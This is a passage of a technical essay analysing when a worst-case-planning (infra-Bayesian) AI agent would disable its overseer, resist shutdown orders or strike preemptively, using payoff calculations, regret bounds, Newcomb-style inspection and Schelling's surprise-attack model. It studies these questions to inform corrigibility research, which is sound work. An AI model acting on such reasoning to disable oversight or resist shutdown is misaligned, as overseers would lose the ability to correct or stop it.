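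Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian agents begin with a prior over many hypotheses, rather than with complete Knightian uncertainty that they gradually reduce. One hypothesis can cap the probability of a stroke, and the agent could learn that this hypothesis was right and plan accordingly. In Kosoy's view, an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about things that are unknowable as well as unknown. Kosoy compared this to assuming the worst possible model of a logical theory, which still lets the agent make any gain it can prove is available.

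Blowing up the laboratory would be a form of preemption, so Kosoy's reply also applies to overseers. If the agent has a hypothesis that limits the chance of hostile intervention to 5%, leaving the overseer alone is worth 9.5 under that hypothesis. But the reply shows only that an infra-Bayesian agent can avoid paranoia about its overseer. Whether the agent does so depends on its hypotheses and how much weight it gives them.

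In the online discussion *Is Infra-Bayesianism applicable to value learning*, Dearnaley made a different objection, that Murphy is more pessimistic than most people. People usually expect to do worse when they don't understand something that affects their plans, but they also expect some good luck and don't assume that everything outside their control will turn out as badly as possible.

Dearnaley interpreted Murphy as a stand-in for entropy, which tends to ruin things because most disordered states are worse than the ones people have arranged. But disorder can improve a very bad situation. Someone who scores less than 20% on a multiple-choice quiz with five options per question would do better by guessing at random. A minefield left over from a war can be worse than a wasteland. In such cases, ignorance and random disturbance don't do what Murphy would choose.

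This objection can greatly change how the agent treats its overseer. Suppose the agent has no idea what a meddling overseer would do, and takes this to mean the overseer would interfere at random, leaving the agent with 5 on average. Leaving the overseer alone would be worth 10 − 5w, where w is now the weight on meddling. The agent would disable the overseer only if w exceeded 20%, compared with 10% if it assumed the worst.

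But people interfere deliberately. A hostile overseer would try to do as much damage as possible and could do far more than random interference would, so Murphy is a reasonable model of that kind of overseer. Most overseers, though, are trying to make the work go well, and an agent that lets Murphy choose their actions ignores this when it plans.

### Is the overseer unknowable?

Kosoy's defence depends on which parts of the world an agent can know about, and overseers are difficult to model. Kosoy told Filan that two agents usually can't both have complete models of each other, although a more powerful agent may be able to model a weaker one. If overseers have help from computers, colleagues and other AI systems, an agent probably can't predict exactly what the overseers will do.

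However, the agent doesn't need to predict everything, because complex things can have simple properties. For example, a sequence can be complex even if all its even-numbered bits are 0. A person's body may be too complex for the agent to model, but the agent can still use an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. A limit on how often the overseer sabotages runs, such as 5%, could be the same kind of property.

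The more serious problem arises if the designers give the agent many detailed hypotheses about its task but none that limits what the overseer might do. In infra-Bayesianism, Murphy decides whatever a hypothesis leaves open, so leaving the overseer alone is worth 0 under every hypothesis. The agent then acts as if its overseer were certain to be hostile, even though the designers never wrote a hypothesis about hostile overseers. The prior can't prevent this, because every hypothesis it covers has the same gap.

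Whether that agent disables its overseer depends on what its hypotheses imply about the attempt. If they leave open whether the attempt would succeed, as well as whether the overseer is hostile, then disabling the overseer is worth 0 in the worst case, the same as leaving it alone. Giving any weight at all to a hypothesis that limits the chance of hostility to 5% would then be enough to make the agent leave the overseer alone.

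If the overseer's only connection to the agent were a cable, the agent would have a reason to prefer cutting it. The agent could be sure that no signal would get through a cut cable even if it knew nothing about the people who might send one, so making it less certain about those people would not weaken its motive. To weaken it, the designers would have to give the agent some limit on how likely those people were to harm it, or make the results of cutting the cable harder to predict.

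A much more capable agent might model its overseers well enough to assign a definite probability to their being hostile. Planning for the worst would then add little to its motive for disabling them, although its greater skill would probably make it willing to do so at a lower probability of hostility.

### The 2026 implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, so a computer can't store them all. But a policy's worst-case value always occurs at a corner of the set, so the program stores only the corners, much as a polygon can be described by its vertices. The update never creates new corners. In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, picks the policy with the highest one, uses it to choose an action, and updates its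 a-measures.

They tested the agent mainly on bandits, which are decision problems modelled on slot machines with several arms. To check that the program worked, they first gave the agent a single a-measure and compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. The two agents behaved identically.

The infra-Bayesian agent then faced Knightian uncertainty. The first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second paid 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process could choose new probabilities within those ranges before every round. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. In the worst case for this policy, the first arm pays with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.4, so the agent averages 0.3 less per round than it would with the best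 choice. Always pulling the first arm could leave it as much as 0.5 per round behind.

The comparison included only Bayesian agents that were each certain of one pair of probabilities, at a corner of the permitted range, so it doesn't show that the infra-Bayesian agent does better than Bayesian agents in general. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen the second arm. They argue that a Bayesian agent needs a prior, which the ranges don't supply, and that a poor choice can lead it to the wrong arm.

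The infra-Bayesian agent also learned nothing from its results. It would have kept pulling the second arm even if the first had paid more often for thousands of rounds. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because a hostile process could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payout once the agent switched.

One could model the choice about the overseer as a bandit of this kind. The first arm, leaving the overseer alone, would give a reward with a probability between 0.85 and 0.99, representing a 1% to 15% chance that the overseer is hostile. The second arm, disabling the overseer, would give a reward with a fixed probability of 0.9. The agent would pull the second arm every time, however often the first had given a reward.

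But the overseer would be back in place at the start of the next round, because the program handles only problems without states. For a bandit, it records only how many times the agent has pulled each arm and how many times that arm has produced a reward, so it can't represent an overseer that stays disabled. Aryal and colleagues list decisions with several steps as future work, and they have already begun some of that work.

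## Would the agent strike early, or could it learn that its overseer is safe?

So far the agent has mostly had to choose between disabling its overseer at once and never disabling it. A real agent could also wait. Waiting makes sense for a worst-case planner if it expects a warning before any hostile act and could probably still protect itself then. Whether it can learn in the meantime that its overseer is safe depends mainly on whether it could recover from being wrong.

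### Waiting for a warning

Suppose some sign, such as an unusual login, always precedes a hostile intervention. The agent can then leave the overseer alone and try to disable it only if the sign appears. Let s be the lowest probability of success that the agent considers possible for such a late attempt. The payoffs are the same as before, and the agent can't rule out a 15% chance of hostility. In the worst case, waiting is worth

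$$0.85 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 9s = 8.5 + 1.35s$$

Disabling the overseer at once is worth 9 if it is certain to work. The agent therefore waits if s exceeds about 37%, and otherwise disables the overseer at once.

The more hostility the agent considers possible, the more confident it has to be that a late attempt would succeed before it will wait. If the upper probability of hostility is 20%, the agent waits only if s exceeds 56%, and if it is 50%, only if s exceeds 89%. Below 10%, the agent waits even if a late attempt had no chance of succeeding, because it has no reason to disable the overseer.

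An honest overseer benefits from this because it keeps control as long as it never gives the warning sign, but false alarms reduce the benefit. If an honest overseer sets off the alarm in 20% of runs, waiting is worth only 8.33 + 1.35s, and s has to exceed about 50% for the agent to wait. An agent that treats every shutdown order as a warning will no longer disable its overseers in advance, but it will still be incorrigible because it will resist every such order.

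Acting early is better for the agent only if an early attempt is more likely to succeed than a late one. If both succeed with probability r, acting early is worth 9r and waiting is worth 8.5 + 1.35r, which is more for any r. The agent therefore has reason to wait if its overseers make their controls equally hard to disable at all times, but it has reason to act early if they plan a sudden shutdown to leave it no time to resist.

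The methods that deter an early attempt may not deter a late one. In the earlier calculation, the agent would not disable its overseer in advance if the attempt had more than a 5.6% chance of failing. After a reliable warning, however, the agent expects 0 whether it does nothing or tries and fails, so it will try even if it is very unlikely to succeed. Only a penalty that left it with less than 0 would stop it.

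### Can free information do harm?

An agent that waits can also gather information about its overseer. For an expected-utility maximiser, free information is never a bad thing in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the idea behind the proof. An agent that doesn't look at the evidence has to pick one action for every case, so it gets the highest of the averages. An agent that looks can pick the best action for each possible piece of evidence e, so it gets the average of the highest values, which is at least as large:

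$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The theorem assumes that the agent has a single probability distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximises expected utility. It also assumes that learning doesn't change the value of the outcomes themselves. Evidence can still disappoint the agent in a particular case.

For example, suppose an expected-utility maximiser thinks its overseer has an 8% chance of being hostile. It values leaving the overseer alone at 9.2. If a perfect test could first reveal whether the overseer was hostile, the agent would disable only a hostile one, and its expected utility would be 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 9 = 9.92. Free information would make this agent better off and less dangerous to honest overseers.

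The theorem can fail for a maximin agent. In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how many of each color are in each urn. A fair coin determines which urn a marble is drawn from, and a bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it's white. The chance of black is 50%, so the bet's expected value is 1 and the agent accepts it.

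Suppose the agent learns which urn the coin selected. That urn could hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so if the agent updates each distribution separately, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%. The worst-case value of the bet falls to −1, so the agent declines it and gets 0. The same happens whichever urn the coin selects. An agent that foresees this will pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

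Statisticians call it dilation when a range of probabilities widens like this no matter what the agent observes. The resulting preference for not knowing is a form of information aversion.

### A report of unknown reliability

Dilation could make an agent disable an overseer that it would otherwise have trusted. Suppose the agent knows there is exactly a 5% chance that its overseer is hostile, and is about to receive a report on whether the overseer is hostile or honest. The report is either true or the opposite of the truth, and the agent has no idea how likely each is. It can make four definite plans.

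| Plan | If reports are always true | If reports are always inverted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone whatever the report | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Disable it whatever the report | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Disable it only after a report of hostility | 9.95 | 8.55 | 8.55 |
| Disable it only after a report of honesty | 8.55 | 9.95 | 8.55 |

The best plan is to leave the overseer alone whatever the report, and randomising can't improve on it.

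Suppose the agent then receives a report that the overseer is hostile, and updates each distribution separately. If reports are always true, the overseer is certainly hostile, and if they are always inverted, it is certainly honest. The chance of hostility, which was exactly 5%, could now be anywhere from 0 to 100%. In the worst case, leaving the overseer alone is now worth 0 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent disables it. The agent would also disable the overseer after a report of honesty, because that report might be inverted. Beforehand, it would have given up as much as 0.5 in value to avoid receiving the report.

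This would be a serious weakness in practice. If the agent doesn't know how reliable a message about its overseer is, whoever sent it could provoke the agent into disabling the overseer, even if the message was praise.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this because it also includes the value the agent expected from the other report. The calculation after a report of hostility is as follows.

| | If reports are always true | If reports are always inverted | Worst case |
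|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 9.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 | 0 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Disable it | 9.5 + 0.05 × 9 = 9.95 | 0 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 | 8.55 |

In each sum, the first number is the value expected from the other report, and the second is the chance of receiving this report. Leaving the overseer alone still has the better worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan. After a report of honesty, the two columns swap and the agent makes the same choice.

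Grünwald and Halpern proved a more general result in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. If an agent knows the exact probability of whatever affects its outcome, but knows nothing about how the evidence relates to it, the agent gets the best worst-case result by ignoring the evidence. In their example, a doctor deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. The doctor knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods but has no idea which, so it is reasonable to ignore the address.

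The result depends on when Murphy, the agent's opponent, chooses a distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) compares games in which the opponent has different information. The agent should follow its best advance plan if the opponent must choose before the observation, but should update on what it has observed if the opponent can choose afterwards. The reliability of a report is normally settled before anyone reads it, so the advance plan seems the better guide here. The answer might differ if an intruder could read the report first and then decide whether to take over the oversight system, but then the agent would have no basis for its figure of 5%.

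Bradley and Steele instead keep the separate updates and replace maximin with a more permissive rule, which excludes only options dominated by others. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to give something up to avoid free evidence, though it may permit the agent to do so. But the rule would do little to protect the overseer. After the report, leaving the overseer alone is worth anything from 0 to 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so neither option dominates and the agent may choose either.

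An agent that follows its advance plan can still learn from a report if it knows something about the report's reliability. In the example, acting on a report of hostility is better than ignoring it if the report has more than a 68% chance of being true. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance is at least 50%. If it updates each distribution separately, it disables the overseer after a report of hostility because the chance could be above 68%, but if it follows its advance plan, it leaves the overseer alone because the chance could be lower than that.

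Favourable reports can also protect an overseer. If the chance of hostility were exactly 15%, the agent would plan to disable its overseer, and a report of unknown reliability wouldn't change that. But if it knew the report had at least a 62% chance of being true, its best plan would be to wait and leave the overseer alone if the report was favourable.

### What regret bounds guarantee

An agent that deals with the same overseer many times can learn from more than a single report. Theorists usually measure learning by regret, the agent's total shortfall compared with the best possible policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round approaches zero, and in that sense the agent learns.

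Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved such a bound for agents that repeatedly choose among arms, each with a fixed credal set that the agent doesn't know at first. In every round, an adversary that can use the whole history picks a distribution from the chosen arm's credal set. Regret is how far the agent's total reward falls short of the most it could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets. Over N rounds, regret is at most on the order of √N, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average shortfall per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

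The proof requires four assumptions. Each credal set must depend only on the expected value of the outcome. Each set must also consist of all the distributions that satisfy certain linear equations. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too steeply. A limited number of unknown parameters must describe all the hypotheses linearly.

The requirement for equations matters for overseers because "this overseer sabotages at most 5% of runs" is an inequality. If the agent could observe only whether a run had been sabotaged, each hypothesis would have to give an exact rate of sabotage or leave the rate entirely open. More detailed observations can solve this problem. Suppose the agent can also observe whether the overseer logs in, and the overseer must log in to sabotage a run. A hypothesis can then set the login rate at exactly 5% and leave open what the overseer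 does after logging in, which limits sabotage to at most 5% of runs.

Kosoy's algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It finds the remaining hypothesis with the highest worst-case value, picks the best arm under it, and keeps choosing that arm until the results narrow down the hypotheses. Suppose the unknown login rate is between 1% and 15%, and leaving the overseer alone is worth 9.9 at 1% and 8.5 at 15%. The agent starts with the most favourable hypothesis, a rate of 1%, so it leaves the overseer alone and counts the logins.

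The agent learns how often its overseer could do damage, but not whether the overseer wants to. If that rate turns out to be 5%, the agent can guarantee itself 9.5 by leaving the overseer alone, so it continues to do so. If the rate is 12%, leaving the overseer alone guarantees only 8.8, so the agent starts disabling it, even if every login so far has been harmless.

With only two arms, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits give a similar guarantee without Kosoy's assumptions. Kosoy's theorem is more useful when the agent has very many options, such as when a city sets the timing of its traffic lights and can't predict how drivers will respond.

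Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the theory to a much wider range of models in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. One of their examples is a household robot. It can assign probabilities to its own movements and to objects, but it can describe people only by a set of distributions, partly because people may react to what it did earlier. Several models can be true of the same environment, since a person who interferes in at most 1% of runs also interferes in at most 15%. An agent with low regret for every model earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees.

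That guarantee can protect an overseer. Suppose an overseer sabotages exactly 1% of runs, and one of the agent's models limits sabotage to 1%. The agent's average reward must then approach at least 9.9. Leaving the overseer alone gives an average of 9.9 and disabling it gives 9, so the agent must disable it in a smaller and smaller share of runs. But if the lowest limit in any of the agent's models were 15%, the guaranteed average would be only 9, which the agent could get by disabling the overseer every time.

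A regret bound therefore limits how much reward the agent loses, which helps the overseer only if disabling the overseer lowers the agent's reward. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a blog post that includes Kosoy's replies, describes an indirect argument for corrigibility based on such bounds. If seizing control of the off switch would score badly, an agent with a proven regret bound won't do it. The post's author suspected that this was too easy and hid the hard part of the problem. Kosoy compared it to cryptography, where a proof of security covers every possible attack, provided its assumptions hold. In the running example, the assumption that seizing control would score badly fails, because an agent that can't rule out a 15% chance of hostility gets a better guaranteed score by disabling the overseer.

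Appel and Kosoy's results also cover tasks with several steps. For episodes with H steps, S possible states and A possible actions, their algorithm's regret over T episodes is of the order of H√(S³AT), again apart from logarithmic factors. An overseer that the agent disables could stay disabled for the rest of an episode, which was impossible in the stateless problems that Aryal and colleagues tested. However, the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and everything resets at the start of the next episode, so even an agent that had been shut down would start again.

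### Losses that end the experiment

In the real world, a hostile shutdown may be permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes the agent's regret grow at least in proportion to time, so the agent can never catch up. Kosoy has added in online discussion that an agent's destruction is a trap from its own point of view, because the agent can't reverse it. On that view, even an honest shutdown is a trap unless the designers make the agent's utility function value shutdown in some other way.

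Kosoy uses a simple example to show why no agent can learn to avoid traps by trial and error alone. In one environment, action a earns a reward of 1 every round, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

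The choice about an overseer could have the same structure. In one world the overseer is honest, and if the agent tried to disable it, people would catch the agent and shut it down for good. In the other the overseer is hostile and will shut the agent down for good unless the agent disables it first. A maximin agent with no probabilities for the two worlds can't guarantee itself anything by choosing either action. If it can randomise and Murphy has to choose a world first, its best plan is to toss a fair coin to decide whether to disable the overseer, so it would disable an honest one half the time.

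The agent can test its overseer by leaving it in place, but if the test goes badly, the agent won't be there to use the result. If the test goes well, the overseer's good behaviour is evidence against some kinds of hostility but not others. Suppose the agent initially gives 85% probability to an honest overseer, 10% to one that sabotages a random 5% of runs, and 5% to one that behaves perfectly until the agent has come to rely on it. An overseer that sabotages at random would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 runs without sabotage. After 100 good runs, the probability of hostility would therefore fall from 15% to about 5.6%, and the agent would no longer have reason to disable the overseer.

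More good runs would hardly reduce it further. An honest overseer and one waiting for its chance produce exactly the same record, so the record can't change the odds between them. The agent might also never collect the record, since at 15% it would disable a hostile-looking overseer at the start unless it expected a warning. Records from other agents that worked under the same overseer would avoid the second problem, but they couldn't distinguish an honest overseer from one that was waiting either.

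A maximin agent can be even harder to reassure. Suppose it thinks the probability that its overseer will turn hostile later could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, and is certain that the overseer is otherwise honest. After a thousand good runs, the range is still 1% to 15%.

In another online exchange, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism and the problem of traps are, roughly, separate issues. Kosoy contrasted infra-Bayesianism with a design that used pessimism to avoid traps but, unlike infra-Bayesianism, assumed that the true environment was among the agent's hypotheses. Both use maximin, so Kosoy thought someone might find a way to combine them. Kosoy has also said that infra-Bayesian agents can learn if there are no traps, or if something like that condition holds. So an infra-Bayesian agent can plan for a hostile shutdown, but the theory doesn't explain how the agent could safely find out whether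 to expect one.

### Asking an advisor

Delegative reinforcement learning, described in Kosoy's 2019 paper, is one answer to the problem of traps. The agent can either act for itself or delegate the action to an advisor. If it delegates, it sees what the advisor does and what happens next. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking the best action.

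The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor. It works in intervals, and at the start of each one it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs. It then follows the best policy under that hypothesis, but delegates to the advisor if the advisor would never take the planned action under at least one remaining hypothesis. It updates its beliefs after every round and discards hypotheses whose probability falls too low.

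In the example with two environments, the agent would delegate its first action. Only one action is safe, so the advisor would take it, and the agent would immediately know which environment it was in.

If the agent plans about M rounds ahead, the bound on delegations grows as the fourth root of M, and the bound on regret grows as M to the three-quarters power. Ignoring constants, an agent that plans 10,000 rounds ahead would delegate about 10 times and lose the equivalent of 1,000 rounds of reward. One that plans 100 million rounds ahead would delegate about 100 times and lose the equivalent of a million rounds, or 1% of the total. But the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and the proof applies only to environments with finitely many states and actions.

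The check before each action is more useful for an overseer than the regret bound. If the advisor would never disable the overseer, the agent won't either, as long as it keeps the true hypothesis on its list. Delegation also helps with an overseer that might turn hostile later. Suppose one hypothesis says that the overseer is about to turn hostile and that leaving it in place would be a trap. If that were true, an advisor who avoids traps would disable the overseer at that point. So if the agent delegates and the advisor leaves the overseer alone, the agent can reject the hypothesis. It could not have done so from the overseer's record of good behaviour, however long.

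This works only because the advisor already knows what the agent needs to learn. If the advisor didn't realise that the overseer was about to turn hostile, it would walk into the trap, and the agent would follow. The theorem also assumes that the advisor is trustworthy under every hypothesis. If the advisor is also the overseer, the agent never considers that the overseer might be hostile, so its motive for disabling the overseer is removed by assumption. Some agents that plan for the worst also hand control to a trusted person, but their pessimism determines when they do so.

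A critic of the approach asked Kosoy what would happen if the agent built a complicated device whose purpose the advisor didn't understand. An agent might disable its overseer in the same way, through a series of steps that each looked harmless. Kosoy replied that the advisor wouldn't do complicated things without understanding them, so the agent couldn't do them either unless it first wrote out an explanation of the kind the advisor might have written. Kosoy conceded that this wasn't a sufficient defence against manipulation, because the agent could present only the arguments for a plan.

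Real advisors also make mistakes. In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy described a research strategy of starting with strong assumptions about people and then weakening them. Kosoy later proposed an approach that allows the advisor to enter traps occasionally. The agent might draw five courses of action from its model of what the advisor would do in the next hour, and carry out the one it expects to work best. If the advisor had a 1% chance of disabling the overseer in that hour, and the agent's model of the advisor was accurate, the agent's chance would be at most about 5%.

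## What changes if the overseer can predict the agent's policy?

People test and inspect AI systems before relying on them, and they may shut down an agent because they expect it to resist, even if it has done nothing yet. If the overseer predicts well and acts before the agent can, an agent that chooses a whole policy in advance has a strong reason to leave the overseer alone. But the same inspections can give the agent a reason to disable the overseer if it can move first.

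### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers study choices of this kind through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). A player may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the player chooses, a predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box if it expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

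Someone who evaluates single acts takes both boxes, because the predictor has already acted and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. If they evaluated policies instead, they would see that players who take one box usually leave with $1 million, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000.

An overseer that inspects an agent before letting it work creates a similar choice. In the running example, leaving the overseer alone is worth 8.5 to an agent that can't rule out a 15% chance of hostility, and disabling it is worth 9 if disabling is certain to work. Suppose the overseer first shuts down any agent that it predicts would disable it, leaving that agent with 0. An agent that is still running has passed the inspection, so it would now gain 0.5 by disabling the overseer, and it will do so if it evaluates single acts.

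An agent that evaluates policies compares them from its position before the inspection. Let a be the probability that the overseer correctly predicts the agent's policy, whichever policy that is. Leaving the overseer alone is worth 8.5a, because a mistaken overseer shuts the agent down anyway. Disabling the overseer is worth 9(1 − a), because the agent gets the chance to do so only if the overseer is mistaken. Leaving is better once a exceeds about 51%. At 90% accuracy, leaving is worth 7.65 and disabling is worth 0.9.

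The more suspicious the agent is, the more accurately the overseer must predict its policy. If the agent's upper probability that the overseer is hostile is 50%, the required accuracy is 64%, and if the upper probability is 90%, the required accuracy is 90%. If it is 100%, the agent values leaving the overseer in place at 0, however well the overseer predicts. Only a perfect predictor could remove that agent's preference for disabling the overseer, and even then the two policies would tie.

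### Giving false predictions unlimited value

An infra-Bayesian agent can't directly adopt the hypothesis that the overseer will foresee its choice, because its hypotheses describe what it might observe after each action and don't refer to its policy. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy described a workaround in which the hypothesis leaves the prediction open for Murphy to choose, but the agent receives unlimited value if its action proves the prediction false. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of the original online posts about infra-Bayesianism, calls this outcome Nirvana.

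In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent's policy is to take only the opaque box. Murphy could leave that box empty by predicting that the agent will take both, but the agent would then disprove the prediction and reach Nirvana, which is the best possible outcome and so can't be the worst case. Murphy therefore has to predict correctly, and the agent gets $1 million. If the agent's policy is to take both boxes, Murphy again has to predict correctly and the agent gets $1,000, so the agent chooses to take one box.

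The agent never reaches Nirvana if the predictor is good, so nothing it observes contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel later found a less artificial version, in which an empty credal set represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the agent ranks its policies the same way.

This method fails when a false prediction stops the agent from disproving it. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Murphy can falsely predict that the agent would take both. The agent then sees the second box empty and never gets to show what it would have done if the box had been full.

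Suppose the overseer predicts perfectly and shuts down any agent that it predicts would disable it. An agent that plans for the worst case still has no reason to prefer cooperation. Its worst case includes being shut down because of a false prediction, even though the overseer never makes one, since the shutdown would prevent the agent from disproving it. Leaving the overseer alone is therefore worth 0 in the worst case. Disabling the overseer is also worth 0, because the overseer can correctly predict it and shut the agent down first.

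A condition called pseudocausality rules out such cases by requiring that nothing in the environment depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability of arising. Kosoy suggested that one could see this as a standard of fairness, since an environment that violates it punishes the agent for choices it never gets to make.

Even a small chance of error restores pseudocausality. Suppose the overseer lets 1% of the agents it has condemned run anyway. If Murphy condemns a cooperative agent, that agent has a 1% chance of reaching Nirvana, and 1% of an unlimited value is still unlimited, so Murphy must predict correctly. Leaving the overseer alone is then worth 8.5, and disabling it is worth 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. A finite reward for disproving a prediction would have to exceed 850 to have the same effect. The earlier calculation with accuracy a therefore holds for an infra-Bayesian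 agent as long as the overseer sometimes errs.

Kosoy also considered adding noise to the agent's own actions, so that it occasionally does the opposite of what it intended. This solves the problem with the transparent boxes, but an agent built this way would sometimes try to disable an overseer it meant to leave alone. Another solution uses infinitely small probabilities, which make the mathematics much more complicated. Kosoy found both solutions a little hacky.

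*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* also contains a theorem that covers perfect predictors. If the agent starts with a suitable set of environments that respond to its policy, it can choose the policy with the best worst case across the set without translating them into ordinary environments. But the agent must already have the right hypotheses about its predictor, and the theorem doesn't show that it could learn them.

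### The Newcomb experiment

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a small version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. The agent could randomise, and the predictor read its policy, including the probabilities. Taking only the opaque box earns more on average when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%. At 90%, it earns $9, compared with $2 for taking both. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy at each level of accuracy.

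The programmers told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to guard against. The result therefore supports evaluating whole policies, but it doesn't show what pessimism adds.

An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning might behave differently. Aryal and colleagues cite work by Bell and colleagues on learners that estimate a value for each action. When the environment responds to the agent's policy, these learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that still looks best to an agent already following it. Leaving the overseer alone isn't ratifiable in the running example, because an agent that has passed inspection can gain 0.5 by disabling the overseer. These learners therefore can't settle on leaving the overseer alone, even if doing so would earn them far more.

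### Detection and false alarms

A single figure for accuracy hides two different abilities. Let d be the chance that the overseer detects and shuts down an agent that would disable it, and let f be the chance that it shuts down an agent that would have left it alone. Leaving is worth 8.5(1 − f) and disabling is worth 9(1 − d), so the agent leaves the overseer alone when

$$d > f + \frac{1-f}{18}$$

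| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Value of leaving | Value of disabling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 8.5 | 8.1 | Leave |
| 60% | 10% | 7.65 | 3.6 | Leave |
| 60% | 60% | 3.4 | 3.6 | Disable |
| 90% | 90% | 0.85 | 0.9 | Disable |

Inspection can deter an agent only if it condemns dangerous agents more often than safe ones, because otherwise good behaviour doesn't improve the agent's chances. Catching one dangerous agent in ten can be enough if the inspection never condemns a safe one, but catching nine in ten fails if it condemns safe agents just as often. An overseer that becomes nervous and shuts down more agents of both kinds can therefore restore the motive to disable it.

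If the agent doesn't know these rates, it plans for the highest ones its information allows, since either kind of shutdown leaves it with 0. Suppose the detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60% and the false-alarm rate anywhere from 0% to 70%. Leaving the overseer alone is then worth 2.55 and disabling it is worth 3.6, so the agent disables it. If the overseer could prove that its false-alarm rate was at most 10%, leaving it alone would be worth 7.65. Overseers can therefore benefit from keeping agents uncertain about the detection rate, but they should show that the false-alarm rate is low.

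### When the agent can move first

Now suppose the overseer needs a week to act on its prediction, and the agent can disable it on the first day. Detection then comes too late to make disabling the overseer less attractive, but false alarms still make leaving it alone less attractive.

An agent whose upper probability of hostility is only 5% values leaving the overseer alone at 9.5 when there is no inspection, and does so. If the overseer introduces a slow inspection with a 10% false-alarm rate, the value of leaving the overseer alone falls to 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. The inspection therefore causes the agent to disable the overseer, which is the behaviour it was meant to detect. An overseer that understood this would have reason to shut the agent down sooner, which would give the agent reason to act even sooner.

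Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines this problem between nuclear powers. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

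Schelling asked whether fear could build on itself in this way between rational players. In one example, peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking first is worth 0.5, being attacked first is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. If that probability is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. At 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

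If each side's probability of attacking is below 50%, their fears about each other's fears don't make an attack more likely. If either side's probability is above 50%, the other side attacks in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too.

Schelling's players know the probabilities. If they plan for the worst case instead, they can both attack even though neither wants to. Suppose each side thinks the other probably has a 10% chance of attacking, but can't rule out 60%. At 10%, holding back is worth 0.85 and attacking 0.45. At 60%, holding back is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. Two expected-utility maximisers that trusted the lower figure would both hold back and get close to 1 each. Two maximin players would both attack and get 0, and each would take the other's attack as proof that its worry was justified.

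Schelling did find a gradual spiral when the players rely on imperfect warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, each of which may set off an attack by mistake. A side that makes its system more sensitive therefore becomes more dangerous to the other, which may respond by doing the same. Both could gain by reducing sensitivity together, but neither can easily check the other's settings. Schelling suggested that a side might even benefit from paying to improve its opponent's warning system. Similarly, reliable notice of shutdowns may give an agent less reason to disable its overseers in advance.

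### A model of confrontation with an AI agent

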